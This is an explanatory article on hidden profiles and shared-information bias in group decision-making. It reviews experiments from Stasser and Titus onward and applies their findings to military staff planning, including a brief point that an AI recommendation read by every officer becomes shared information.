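# Shared-information bias and hidden profiles when a military staff consults one AI source

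## What a hidden profile is, and why a military staff can face one

A hidden profile is a group decision in which each member holds some of the relevant facts, and the facts each one holds favour a worse option, while all the facts together favour a better one. The group is likely to choose the better option only if members tell one another what the others do not yet know. Social psychologists have set groups such tasks since 1985. Looking back on two decades of these experiments, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, concluded that groups mostly fail them by discussing what everybody knew beforehand and choosing the option it supports. Military headquarters divide their knowledge among specialists and must then combine it for one commander, so the same failure could occur there. The early experiments did not include a source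 like an AI system that every officer consults.

Shared information means the facts that every member of a group holds before discussion starts. Unique information, which many papers call "unshared", means the facts that only one member holds at that point. A fact that two members out of four know falls in between, and the early theory set such cases aside to keep the two categories distinct. When shared and unique information favour the same option, psychologists call this a manifest profile. Members may learn something from one another, but the option that looked best before the meeting should still look best after it. In a hidden profile, the unique facts favour a different option from the shared ones, and no member can see this alone.

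Shared-information bias is the tendency of groups to mention, repeat and weigh shared information more than unique information. The bias arises during discussion, whereas a hidden profile depends on who knows what before discussion starts. Textbooks sometimes treat the two as the same thing; the University of Kansas' *Shared Information Bias*, for example, gives "the hidden profile problem" as another name for the bias. The bias can lead a group to miss the better option when it faces a hidden profile. With a manifest profile, even a strongly biased group can still choose well, though its members will learn little from each other.

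The "better" option here is the one that most of the group's combined information supports, as the psychologists who devised the task explained in a footnote. This definition is more careful than calling that option the correct solution, as some researchers do, including Faulmüller in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, because the group as a whole may still lack some decisive fact. A military staff can pool everything it knows and still lose because of something nobody in the headquarters had heard of.

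### The student-president experiment

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reported the founding experiment on hidden profiles. Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students at Miami University to act as a political caucus and pick the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate had a profile of 16 items, such as grade average, hobbies, and views on dormitory visiting hours or local drinking rules. Other students had rated the items as positive, neutral or negative. Candidate A had eight positive items, four neutral and four negative. Candidates B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative, so A was the strongest across all 16 items.

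In some groups every member read all of this. In the others, each member read ten of the 16 items about each candidate: eight that all four members saw and two that nobody else had. Stasser and Titus divided the items so that A would look weak to each reader. Each member saw only two of A's eight good points but all four of the bad ones. The group as a whole still had every item, and if each member had mentioned their two good points about A, the group would have heard all eight.

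Stasser and Titus divided the facts in two ways. In the first version, every member saw all of B's good points and only one of the bad ones, to give the group an early consensus for B. In the second, two members had reason to lean towards B and two towards C. Stasser and Titus expected the second version to help, because people who disagree have a reason to examine the evidence more thoroughly.

The students read their descriptions, privately noted a preference, handed the descriptions back and wrote down what they could remember. Then they met, reached a group decision, and filled in a second private questionnaire. They had all been told beforehand that their information might be incomplete and that other members might know things they did not.

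| Distribution of the facts | Students who preferred A before discussion | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|
| Every member has all the facts | 67% | 83% of 18 groups |
| Divided, every member's facts favour B | 25% | 24% of 21 groups |
| Divided, two members lean to B and two to C | 21% | 12% of 17 groups |

Overall, 18 percent of the 38 groups with divided information chose A, compared with 83 percent of the groups with full information. The 83 percent is the right baseline because even students who had read everything did not all agree that A was best.

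Comparing the figures within each row of the table is more informative. With full information, groups did better than their members had done alone. With divided information, discussion could in principle have raised support for A from about a quarter of the students to near the level of the fully informed groups, but it did not. In the version that favoured B, the share of students who privately preferred B rose from 61 percent before discussion to 75 percent after. The planned disagreement between B and C did not help either. Groups in that version chose A slightly less often, though the difference was too small to mean much.

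Seven groups with divided information chose A, and in each of them at least two members had, by chance, preferred A from the start. Across the whole experiment, when three or four members of a group initially preferred the same candidate, that candidate won in 30 groups out of 31.

Stasser and Titus report what the students remembered afterwards but give no count of what they said aloud, so what happened inside the discussions is less certain. After the meeting, students with divided information recalled more of the winner's good points than before, although most of them had already read those points. They did not recall significantly more of the winner's bad points, which were largely the facts their colleagues could have told them. This fits Stasser and Titus's explanation that members tend to bring up facts that several people hold and facts that support what they already prefer. Probability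 can explain the first tendency, since a fact that four people know has four chances of being mentioned.

They limited their claims to unstructured, face-to-face discussion among people who must reach a consensus on a question of judgement that has no agreed method of proof. A military staff fits only part of that description.

### How a staff prepares a decision

The commander of any sizeable unit plans with a staff, whose sections each cover their own field, such as intelligence, operations, logistics or engineering. The U.S. Army's standard method for turning a mission into a plan is the military decision-making process. *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023) describes it as a systematic way for commanders and staffs to solve problems and prepare effective decisions. In the order followed by the chapters of the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process*,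 the staff receives the mission, analyses it, develops several courses of action (the alternative plans open to the commander), analyses each of them and compares them. In the U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a reference guide for staff officers, the last two steps are the commander's approval and the writing of orders.

Much of the analysis is a war game, in which the staff plays each course of action through against the enemy's likely moves. Officers then often compare the courses of action in a matrix. As Schropfer explains in *Army Chemical Review*, they rank them on each of several criteria, with 1 for the best, and use the result to recommend one to the commander. He is concerned that staffs weight the criteria badly and so get a wrong answer. A more basic limit is that a fact no one raises cannot affect the rankings.

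In a division, a formation of many thousands of soldiers, this work is more or less continuous. According to the U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a division staff's regular meetings mirror the planning steps: a daily update works as a short mission analysis, a working group develops courses of action, and another briefing supports their approval. These meetings are among the main chances for one section to learn what another knows.

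Each section arrives with a staff estimate, its continuing assessment of the situation in its own field, which the Army calls a "running estimate". In the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process*, staff estimates are among the inputs to the war game, and refined estimates are among its results.

The Army's template for a written estimate shows how thoroughly staff work is divided by specialism. *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2*, a 2024 paper on large-scale combat operations by Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues, reproduces the template. Each staff section describes how terrain and weather affect its functional area, what the enemy can do to that area, and what equipment and people it has available. It also lists the facts and assumptions that bear on its field. All sections then judge the courses of action by the same criteria, and each recommends the one that its own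 field can best support.

### Why the division of labour creates unique information

An arrangement like this deliberately gives each section unique information. The engineers keep track of the bridging equipment so that the intelligence officer does not have to, and the intelligence officer reads reports that the engineers never see. Villanueva and colleagues expect the section responsible for a scarce asset, such as bridging, decontamination equipment or the radars that locate enemy guns, to be the headquarters' expert on it. There would be little reason to have sections if every officer knew everything. Stasser and Titus made a similar point about groups in general, noting that people often put experts together in the belief that each will know something the others do not.

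Facts do not pass easily from one section to another. Villanueva and colleagues complain that the long form of the estimate is hard to digest for anyone outside the section that wrote it. Small Wars Journal (2025) later published the same complaint in the same words. Villanueva and colleagues also found that staffs tend to give commanders too much raw data. They advise sections to brief conclusions, recommendations and risks, and to leave out the underlying "homework" unless somebody asks for it. In their example, if the facts are 2, 4 and 3, the commander needs to hear the sum, 9.

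That is sensible advice for a commander short of time, and the paper is a proposal by experienced observers, not doctrine. But when a section briefs only its conclusion, the conclusion becomes shared information and the facts behind it stay unique to that section, a side effect they do not discuss. Another officer might have noticed that the 4 changes his own sum, but he never hears of it. Villanueva and colleagues do want estimates open to the whole staff at all times and officers ready to show their working, so others can find the facts if they think to look. Greitemeyer and colleagues note that, in practice, hardly anyone knows before a discussion which information is shared.

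A hidden profile is dangerous because the facts everyone has favour one plan while the facts scattered among individual officers favour another. Unique information does not always create this conflict. The logistics officer's private facts will often support the same plan as everybody else's, and the staff will then choose well however little it exchanges. Nobody can tell from their own papers which situation the staff is in.

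There are also good reasons to expect a staff to do better than the students did. Officers keep their documents, while the students had to work from memory. Officers also know one another's specialities, follow a set procedure, and advise a commander who makes the decision, so they need not all agree. Finding out whether these differences are enough requires evidence on professionals, which the student experiment does not provide.

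### Two routes

In an invented example, four officers must recommend a northern or a southern route for a column of vehicles. All four know three advantages of the northern route: it is shorter, it is paved throughout, and woods hide much of it from the air. All four also know one advantage of the southern route, which is that it is wide enough for vehicles to pass each other.

The southern route has four more advantages, each known to only one officer. The intelligence officer has a report that enemy patrols have left the southern valley. The logistics officer knows that a fuel point will open there by morning. The engineer has learned that the southern bridge can carry the heaviest vehicles. The civil affairs officer has heard that the villages along the southern road are empty, so the column will not meet refugees.

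If every advantage counts the same, each officer prefers North by 3 to 2, because he sees three points for North and two for South, the common one and his own. When the officers pool their points, South leads 5 to 3. Stasser and Titus explained their theory with an example built the same way, with three people and eleven facts.

Each of the four has correctly added up what he knows. A vote would not help, because all four would choose North. If the officers brief only their conclusions, the commander hears the same recommendation from four specialists and may mistake it for four separate confirmations, even though all four rest on the same three facts.

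Correcting the mistake also takes more than one remark. Suppose the engineer mentions the bridge. The other three officers now count 3 to 3, but the engineer still prefers North because he or she has learned nothing new. If the logistics officer then mentions the fuel point, the engineer and the logistics officer each count 3 to 3, and the remaining two favour South by 4 to 3. South leads in everyone's count only after a third officer shares a new fact. A discussion that stops after one or two new facts can therefore still end with the staff choosing North.

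The example depends on each officer weighing everything he knows. The estimate template encourages officers to keep to their own fields. If they did so strictly and left the shared facts aside, each might report that his field favours South, and the commander would hear four different arguments for it. The more they reason from the facts they all share, the more their advice will converge on North.

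So far that picture consists of four facts about two roads. What changes when all four officers have also read the same AI recommendation?

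## Why groups mention shared facts more often

Once all four officers have read an AI recommendation, it becomes shared information. Shared information has an advantage in any meeting, regardless of its quality or source, because more people can mention it. Stasser and Titus treated discussion as a kind of sampling because members usually contribute only part of what they know. Here, "collective sampling model" refers to a short formula for the part of their explanation that concerns how many members know a fact, not what members prefer.

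### The formula

Suppose that every officer who holds a fact has the same chance, p, of bringing it up at some point in the meeting. The chance that one particular holder keeps silent about it is then 1 − p. If n officers hold the fact, and what each one does has no effect on the others, the chance that all of them keep silent is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them mentions the fact is whatever remains:

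1 − (1 − p)^n

Cruz (1994) writes the model in this form in *Modeling the Sharing and Integration of Information in Group Decision Making Discussions*. He calculates the advantage of a shared fact by subtracting p, the chance that a unique fact comes up, from the chance that a shared fact does. The advantage disappears only if nobody mentions anything (p = 0) or everybody mentions everything (p = 1).

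If each of four officers independently has a 0.4 probability of mentioning a fact they know, a fact that all four know comes up with probability 1 − 0.6^4, or about 0.87. A fact that only one of them knows comes up with probability 0.40. This difference arises even if no officer prefers shared facts or deliberately withholds information.

| Officers who hold the fact | p = 0.2 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.7 |
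|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 36% | 64% | 91% |
| 4 | 59% | 87% | 99% |
| 8 | 83% | 98% | over 99% |

Reading down a column shows the effect of group size. At p = 0.4, a fact that everyone knows is almost certain to come up in a staff of eight, while a unique fact has the same 40 percent chance as in a staff of four. The value 0.4 is invented, and it is unfavourable because the gap between shared and unique facts in a group of four is widest when p is about 0.37. The gap narrows as members become more forthcoming than that.

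### What the formula implies for the two routes

In the two-route example, the officers share three points for North and one for South, and each of the four officers also holds one unique point for South. If all the shared facts come up, South leads among the facts mentioned only when at least three of the four unique facts also come up. At p = 0.4, the chance of that is about 18 percent. The chance of a tie, with exactly two unique facts mentioned, is about 35 percent, and North leads in a little under half of all meetings.

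Shared facts can also go unmentioned, and all four come up in only 57 percent of meetings. Allowing for this raises South's chance of leading to about 28 percent, because some of North's points go unmentioned too. North is still the most likely to lead, at about 40 percent.

If all the shared facts come up, p would have to be about 0.61 for South to have an even chance of leading. Giving each of the four southern facts to a second officer before the meeting would have a similar effect. Each fact would then come up with probability 0.64, and South's chance of leading would rise from 18 to about 55 percent.

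When a larger proportion of the facts is shared, shared facts make up more of what the officers hear, although the chance that any single fact comes up stays the same. In the example, four of the eight facts are shared. On average the officers will mention 3.5 of the shared facts and 1.6 of the unique ones, so shared facts make up 69 percent of those mentioned. With eight shared facts and four unique ones, the figure would be 81 percent. With four shared and eight unique, it would be 52 percent, still well above the one third of the staff's facts that are shared.

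### Where the assumptions fail

The assumption that p is the same for every fact is the less realistic of the two. Stasser and Titus thought that people more readily remember facts that support their current preference, and that a "norm of advocacy" leads members to argue for the option they prefer. Suppose each officer mentions a point for North with probability 0.5 and a point for South with probability 0.3. Even if all the shared facts come up, the chance that at least three of the unique facts also come up falls from 18 to 8 percent.

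In most hidden-profile experiments, the shared facts also support what members already prefer, so it is hard to tell how much of the bias arises because more members know those facts and how much because members argue for their preference. Cruz showed that forgetting cannot account for all of it. Before the groups met, he asked students to write down what they remembered, and he then filmed their discussions. When most of the facts each student had read were shared, the groups left out about 36 percent of the better candidate's good points, even though at least one member had just written them down. The figure was 15 percent for that candidate's bad points, which everybody had read.

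People may also leave out a fact because they assume their colleagues already know it. *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (Westby and Riedl, 2022) draws on earlier research to suggest that people make this assumption because they attribute their own knowledge to others. An engineer who assumes everyone knows about the bridge will see no reason to mention it.

The formula also assumes that mentions are independent, which is doubtful. Four officers may all think a shared fact is too obvious to mention. If they always stay silent together, the fact is no more likely to come up than if only one of them knew it, and the formula overstates the advantage of shared facts. One remark can also remind somebody of another fact, and a long discussion of the paved road leaves less time for the logistics officer to mention the fuel point.

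Members' beliefs about their task also affect the bias. Stasser and Stewart (1992), in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, had students read a murder mystery and discuss it in groups. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to solve the case, while others believed they did not and would have to make a judgement. Greitemeyer and colleagues count this among the few experiments that reduced the bias, which was weaker when the task appeared to have a definite solution. A staff choosing between courses of action can seldom assume that a definite solution exists.

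### Tests of information load, structure and group size

In 1987, Stasser and Titus varied how much information group members had to handle. Greitemeyer and colleagues report that the bias in that study was weaker when the load was lighter. The formula implies this if people with less to remember mention a larger share of it. With four members, raising p from 0.4 to 0.7 narrows the gap between shared and unique facts from 47 to 29 percentage points.

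According to Greitemeyer and colleagues, none of three studies found that telling groups to collect all the facts before anyone stated a preference reduced the bias, and the instruction may even have increased it. The earliest of the three, by Stasser, Taylor and Hanna in 1989, tested this kind of structured discussion in groups of three and six.

If a structured discussion encourages every member to say more, both shared and unique facts become more likely to come up. Shared facts gain more when p, the chance that a member mentions a fact they know, is low. In a group of four, raising p from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 28 percentage points to the chance that a fact known to all four comes up, and 20 points to the chance for a fact known to only one.

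The group may still be better off. In the two-route example, again assuming all the shared facts come up, the same increase in p raises South's chance of leading from about 3 to 18 percent. The size of the bias is therefore an imperfect guide to how well a group will decide. Winquist and Larson (1998) reported a consistent result in *Information pooling*, a study in which three-person groups had to work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. The groups talked more about their shared facts, but only the amount of unique information they discussed affected how good their decisions were.

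Cruz tested group size and the proportion of shared facts together, using a rival model of his own. He let the chance of mentioning a fact change during the discussion. At the start, members say only what supports their preference. As they talk, they notice that the conversation has become more one-sided than what they know, and they begin to mention facts on the other side. If s is the proportion of shared facts, the chance that a remark after t turns contains a shared, supportive fact is

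s + (1 − s)(1 − α)^t

where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly members correct the imbalance. The chance starts at 1 and drifts down towards s. Cruz calculated the advantage of shared facts after 50 turns, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. It came to 0.29 for four people with 38 percent shared facts and 0.46 for eight people with 44 percent. At 67 percent it was 0.68 for both sizes. He therefore expected small groups with few shared facts to do better than all the others.

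He put 600 students into 50 groups of four and 50 groups of eight. Each group chose twice among three invented applicants for an assistant professor post, once with a low proportion of shared facts and once with a high one. Ten groups of each size served as controls and received all the facts.

| Group size | Low proportion of shared facts | 67% shared | All facts shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 60% chose the best candidate (38% shared) | 12.5% | 100% |
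| Eight | 25% chose the best candidate (44% shared) | 27.5% | 100% |

The results match the prediction, but two problems weaken them as evidence for the model. Members of the four-person groups with few shared facts were already more likely to favour the best candidate before they met, though Cruz adjusted for this statistically and the difference remained. The low proportion of shared facts also differed slightly between the two group sizes, because he could not divide the facts evenly enough.

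The formula does not mean that larger groups always decide worse. When 67 percent of the facts were shared, Cruz's groups of eight did no worse than his groups of four. Tausczik and Huang gave a hidden-profile task to online discussion groups of 4 to 32 people, and individuals in the medium-sized groups performed best. They suggest that larger groups tend to share more facts but find it harder to clear up misunderstandings.

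### Unique facts tend to come up later

The formula gives the chance that a fact comes up at some point, but not when. The order matters because a group can stop at any time. Suppose the four officers speak in turn, and each mentions a randomly chosen fact they hold that nobody has mentioned yet. The first speaker holds four shared facts and one unique fact, so the chance of mentioning a shared one is 80 percent. If that happens, the next speaker has three unmentioned shared facts and one unique fact, and the chance falls to 75 percent.

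After one round, the staff will have heard, on average, 2.9 of the four shared facts and 1.1 of the four unique ones. If the officers continue until they have mentioned everything, an average of 2.9 of the last four facts will be unique. A commander who closes the discussion after one round has about a 4 percent chance of hearing three or more of the unique facts.

Larson (1997), in *Modeling the entry of shared and unshared information into group discussion*, reviews a dynamic version of the sampling model, which predicts that groups discuss shared facts before unique ones, and provides a computer program that researchers can use to generate predictions for their own experiments. Larson, Foster-Fishman and Keys (1994), in *Information sharing in decision-making groups*, asked three-person groups to choose the best of three candidates to teach an introductory psychology course. Groups without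 training in group decision-making followed the predicted order. Trained groups discussed more facts of both kinds, and the balance between them did not shift as the discussion went on. Groups brought up facts more slowly when the researchers made the task more important.

Larson, Foster-Fishman and Franz (1998), in *Leadership style and the discussion of shared and unshared information*, again found that shared facts came up earlier in discussion than unique facts and were more likely to be mentioned at all. Groups whose leader encouraged participation discussed more facts, both shared and unique, than groups with a directive leader.

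A long enough discussion should therefore correct some of the early imbalance, provided that members avoid repeating themselves. Greitemeyer and colleagues explain that this often fails to happen because many groups use the meeting to compare and negotiate preferences, and once they agree on an option, members see little point in raising more facts. In a hidden profile, the early agreement is usually on the worse option, and the discussion ends just as members would have become more likely to mention unique facts.

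Westby and Riedl studied 29 online teams of five people who had five minutes to solve a fictional art theft. For each question, every member received one shared clue and one private clue. The more successful teams sent their most useful information early, before their members' beliefs converged.

More discussion time may not be enough to bring out unique facts or improve decisions. Cruz expected longer discussions to do both, but he found neither effect. His groups talked for only seven or eight minutes on average, and some for less than one minute. He also used a rough measure, subtracting the negative remarks about each candidate from the positive ones without counting unique facts separately. The order of facts within a discussion can still shift as Larson describes, even if longer discussions do not lead to better decisions.

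### Repetition

Groups also repeat shared facts more often than unique ones. The formula does not explain this, because it covers only whether somebody mentions a fact at all. Once the engineer has told the others about the bridge, all four officers know about it and any of them could bring it up again. If only the number of officers who know a fact mattered, they would then be as likely to mention the bridge again as the paved road.

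In Cruz's groups of four with 67 percent shared facts, members mentioned the best candidate's four bad points, which all of them had read, 7.8 times on average, or about 2.0 times per point. They mentioned the same candidate's eight good points, each of which only one member had read, 6.7 times, or about 0.8 times per point. In the groups of eight, the rates were 2.2 and 0.9. The counts include some things that students misremembered, and the shared facts were again the ones that suited most members' preferences. Still, an average of two mentions per shared fact means that groups kept returning to what they all knew.

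One likely reason is that people respond less enthusiastically to a new fact than to one they already know. The National Communication Association points out that colleagues who hear a fact second-hand cannot confirm it and may not fully trust it. The person who raised it may then let it drop. A leader can work against this by repeating new facts. In three-person teams of physicians, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996), in *Diagnosing groups*, found that team leaders repeated more of the case information than other members did, and repeated unique facts at a steadily increasing rate as the discussion went on.

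Repetition may also explain a result that the sampling model cannot easily explain. In 1990 Boster, Hale and Mongeau ran a version of the student-president experiment with two applicants for an academic post, and made the task more attractive to some groups to increase members' effort. Cruz reports that 60 percent of these groups chose the better applicant, even though the facts their members started with favoured the other one. The less motivated groups mostly failed, as Stasser and Titus's groups had. Both kinds of group were equally likely to mention facts that went against their initial preference, so whether those facts were mentioned cannot explain why the groups' decisions differed. Boster and his colleagues did not count how often each fact was mentioned, and Cruz suggests that the successful groups may have repeated these facts more. Alternatively, he suggests, the less motivated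 groups heard the same facts but gave more weight to those that agreed with their initial preference.

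## Why a unique fact often fails to change the decision

Boster's less motivated groups failed even though they mentioned the right facts. Greitemeyer and colleagues found a similar problem when they had each member of a three-person group argue for every option in turn, regardless of private opinion. These groups discussed more facts than groups that talked freely, and they raised more and more unique facts over four tasks, but their decisions did not improve significantly with practice.

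A fact can come up in a meeting and still have little effect on the outcome. Researchers have proposed several causes, which normally occur together. Most of the experiments below remove one or more of these causes to test whether people still choose badly.

### Preferences that members bring to the meeting

Gigone and Hastie (1993), in *The Common Knowledge Effect*, found that a fact influenced a group's judgement more when more members had known it before the discussion. Groups of three read short descriptions of students, and each member judged the students' grades alone before the group agreed on a joint judgement.

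A unique fact can fail to change a decision even when nobody hides it. In an invented case, three officers each estimate how many hours a column will need, and anyone who knows about a damaged culvert adds three hours. The average estimate rises by three hours if all three know about the culvert before they meet, but by one hour if only the engineer does. In general, when k of n members know a fact that changes an individual estimate by d, the average changes by kd/n. If the group settles near the average of its members' first estimates, the engineer's fact gets about a third of the weight it would have had if all three had known it beforehand, even if he mentions it and nobody disputes it.

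A group can't average its members' choices between two routes, but comparing preferences has a similar effect. The four officers in the earlier example would choose North whatever facts they mentioned during the discussion.

Unique facts often fail to change the decision, and members' silence about them cannot be the whole explanation. Faulmüller and her colleagues point out that Gigone and Hastie found that groups made little use of unique facts even when they had pooled enough of them, but did not explain why. Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Effects of Consensus Information and Task Demonstrability on Preference-Consistent Information Evaluation*, take this result to mean that members negotiate over the preferences they arrived with. But members may also have considered the new facts and found them unconvincing.

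### Facts that contradict a first choice

*Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm* (Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, 2003) tested participants individually to separate these possibilities. Each participant read incomplete information about job candidates and stated a preference. They then read the transcript of an invented discussion in which three people exchanged every fact but reached no decision. Finally, they rated the facts and chose again.

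Most participants whose initial information was misleading still failed to find the best candidate. They rated facts that supported their first preference more highly than facts that contradicted it, and this difference statistically accounted for their tendency to keep that preference. Omitted facts and hasty agreement cannot explain the result, because every participant had seen all the facts and none had negotiated with others.

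People can evaluate facts in this preference-consistent way without deceiving themselves. Faulmüller and her colleagues suggest that people examine a fact more closely when it conflicts with what they believe, and accept one that fits without much testing. Someone who looks for weaknesses mainly in unwelcome facts will find most weaknesses there.

The two-route example shows roughly how large the bias must be to keep an officer on the northern road. Suppose he has heard everything, so that South leads by five points to three. If he gives the northern points full weight and all the southern points only a fraction w, he will switch to South when 5w > 3, so a moderate discount, to a weight of 0.6 or less, is enough to prevent the switch. If he discounts only the three southern points that are new to him, he will switch when 2 + 3w > 3, so the discount would have to be severe, to a weight of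 a third or less.

Faulmüller and her colleagues set out to correct a flaw in the 2003 transcript. Whenever a speaker mentioned a shared fact, the other speakers confirmed that they had it too. For misled readers, most of the confirmed facts supported their own wrong choice, so the confirmation might have kept them from changing it. In the new version, two invented colleagues always held facts that favoured candidate B. Some participants began with facts favouring B and others with facts favouring C. If confirmation were responsible, those who started with C should have moved to B, but 58 percent stayed with C and only 19 percent moved to B. Among those who started with B, the same share, 58 percent, stayed.

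A second experiment replaced the transcript with plain lists, one for each member of an imagined group of three. It also included real groups.

| What participants did | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Read one complete list, alone | 87% of 15 people |
| Read all three members' lists at once, alone | 78% of 18 people |
| Read one list, stated a preference, then read the other two, alone | 25% of 16 people |
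| Read one list each, stated a preference, then discussed in threes | 7% of 15 groups |

The people who scored 78 percent and those who scored 25 percent saw the same three lists. The main difference is that the lower-scoring group had committed to a choice after the first list. A smaller difference is that their first list was labeled "Your information", and people tend to value facts more when they regard them as their own. There were few participants, but the gap is much too wide to attribute to chance.

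Faulmüller and her colleagues then asked how much of the groups' failure this bias could produce by itself. If each of three members has a 25 percent chance of seeing the right answer after hearing everything, a majority will see it with probability 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³, or about 16 percent. If one member who sees it can always persuade the others, the group will choose it with probability 1 − 0.75³, or about 58 percent. The real groups chose the right answer 7 percent of the time, which is not significantly below 16 percent but is far below 58. So the bias could explain nearly all of the failure in groups that follow the majority. Even if one member could always persuade the others, the bias would still lead about four in ten groups to the wrong answer.

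### Approval for familiar facts

Confirmation by others still matters, although it is not what held those participants to their first choice. A fact gains credibility when another member can vouch for it, an effect known as social validation, and this may also benefit the person who mentions the fact. Wittenbaum, Hubbell and Zuckerman proposed in *Mutual Enhancement* (1999) that members think better of one another when they exchange shared facts. The listener recognises the fact and takes the speaker to be well informed, and also feels more competent because someone else thought the same fact worth mentioning. The listener's smiles and favourable comments then encourage the speaker to keep mentioning shared facts.

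The effect was reported in three experiments. The second indicated that it did not depend on whether participants liked their partner or thought the partner held similar opinions, which counts against the simplest rival explanation.

Mojzisch, Kerschreiter, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014), in *The Consistency Principle in Interpersonal Communication*, found another rival explanation in the original materials. Participants who received mostly shared facts got a fairly balanced picture of the two candidates, while those who received mostly unique facts got a list that largely contradicted their preference. The second group might have rated their partner lower for disagreeing with them.

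Mojzisch and colleagues therefore varied separately whether the facts were shared and whether they supported the student's preference. Their 183 students believed they were working with a partner in another room to choose between two job applicants. The partner did not exist, but each student received ten handwritten facts supposedly from this partner. Either eight of the ten were shared or eight were unique. Independently of that, either eight supported the student's preference or eight opposed it. The students then rated their own competence and the partner's on a nine-point scale.

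Whether the facts were shared and whether they were agreeable both affected the ratings, and neither effect depended on the other. Average ratings were 5.73 after mostly shared facts and 5.35 after mostly unique ones. They were 5.79 after mostly agreeable facts and 5.26 after mostly disagreeable ones. In a hidden profile, the important facts are usually both unique and disagreeable, and that combination produced the lowest rating, 5.03, compared with 5.91 for facts that were shared and agreeable. These gaps are all less than one point, but a speaker may get the same cool reception several times in one meeting.

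In one result that contradicts the 1999 theory, the students wrote more positive comments about partners who had sent mostly unique facts than about those who had sent mostly shared ones. People seem to appreciate new information when asked how helpful it was, even while they rate its source as slightly less competent. Mojzisch and colleagues found no such split for preferences, since partners who sent facts that fit the student's preference received both higher ratings and warmer comments. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2003), in *Präferenzkonsistenz und Geteiltheit von Information als Einflussfaktoren auf Informationsbewertung*, had likewise found that agreement with a person's preference had an effect whether or not a fact was shared. Their participants also preferred to discuss and ask for facts that fit their preference.

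Some people need this approval less than others. According to *The Collective Preference for Shared Information*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, leaders, experts and high-status members already have a reputation for competence, and they mention more unique information than others do. If that holds in a headquarters, a junior officer has more to lose by raising an awkward fact than the chief of staff does.

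### Hearing everyone's preference first

Meetings often begin with each member saying which option they favour. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, tested how this affects the discussion that follows. In three of their four experiments, participants did not hold a discussion. They read part of the information about some job candidates, and the researchers gave some of them false reports of the other members' preferences. Everyone then received the information that the others supposedly held. Those who received no reports of the others' preferences were more likely to find the best candidate.

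These participants had the same facts, and no colleague was present to argue with them, so omitted facts and pressure during the discussion cannot explain the difference. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt traced it to attention. A memory test suggested that people who knew the others' preferences had paid less attention to the facts (Jarrett, 2010, *Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences*). Someone who thinks they already know where the group stands has less reason to read carefully.

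The fourth experiment used 60 real groups of three students, and those that began by sharing their preferences again did worse. Mojzisch told Jarrett that nine out of ten group discussions start this way.

It also matters whether the others agree. Rothmund and colleagues gave 120 students descriptions of two equally suitable applicants for a travel agency job and asked them to choose one. Some students then learned that two of their three fellow members had made the same choice, some learned that all three had disagreed, and the rest learned nothing about the others' choices. All the students then read three more sheets, supposedly from the other members, which together showed that the applicant they had not chosen was better.

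Students who believed they were in the majority judged the new facts with a stronger bias towards their own choice than students in the minority did, which partly explained why they were less likely to change to the better applicant. The bias appeared only for the unique facts, which the students were reading for the first time. They had already judged the shared facts before learning what anyone else thought.

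Rothmund and colleagues also told half of the students that objective criteria would show which applicant was better. This reduced the bias, but only among students who had heard nothing about the others' preferences. In a hidden profile, most members initially favor the worse option. If they open by sharing recommendations, they learn that they are in the majority just before they hear the facts that should change their minds.

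### Errors that nobody else can correct

Students in the earlier experiments might have chosen badly because they disagreed about what makes a good candidate, or because little depended on their answer. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2009) removed both possibilities to look for a simpler cause. They gave students only ratings of each characteristic, with a dollar value for each rating. Each positive rating of the winning candidate earned every group member a dollar, a neutral one earned nothing, and a negative one cost 50 cents.

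Twenty-four students chose among candidates over five rounds, in groups of four that the researchers reshuffled each round. In the first three rounds, the students handed back their information sheets before the discussion, as in Stasser and Titus's study, and 2 of 18 groups found the best candidate. Paying for the right answer did not help. In the last two rounds, the students kept their sheets, and all 12 groups found the best candidate. Keeping the sheets helped, though practice may have contributed because those rounds came last. Nobody had learned between rounds which candidates they should have chosen.

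The researchers also worked out how much a group has to remember. In one of their rounds the shared facts were worth $6 in favour of the worse candidate, and the unique facts $10 in favour of the better one. If each student remembers any given fact with probability p, and mentions everything he or she remembers, the better candidate comes out ahead on average when

10p > 6[1 − (1 − p)^4]

The bracket is the chance that at least one of four people remembers a shared fact. The condition requires p to be above about 0.58, but the students remembered 33 percent. At that rate, the worse candidate leads by about $1.50, even if the group is unbiased and discusses everything its members recall.

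A second experiment, with 32 students, cut the number of ratings per candidate from 16 to seven, of which each student saw four. The students now recalled 85 percent correctly. By the same reasoning, 78 percent of the groups should have found the best candidate, but only 35 percent did, about the rate expected from guessing.

Most of the shortfall came from errors. The students remembered 13 percent of their ratings wrongly, for example as positive when the sheet had said negative. Somebody usually noticed a mistake about a shared fact, and groups corrected 124 of 141 of these, but nobody else could recognise a mistake about a unique fact. In 21 of the 26 failures, correcting the wrong unique facts might have changed the outcome. Lightle and colleagues estimate that groups would have succeeded 67 percent of the time if they had been able to correct unique facts as often as shared ones. Students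 were also worse at remembering bad points about their favourite, but removing that bias would have raised the success rate to 40.5 percent at most.

Groups may also talk so much about what they all know because members who remember a shared fact differently need time to settle who is right. Lightle and colleagues conclude that the structure of the task and poor memory account for most of the failure, and that groups may process information better than psychologists had believed.

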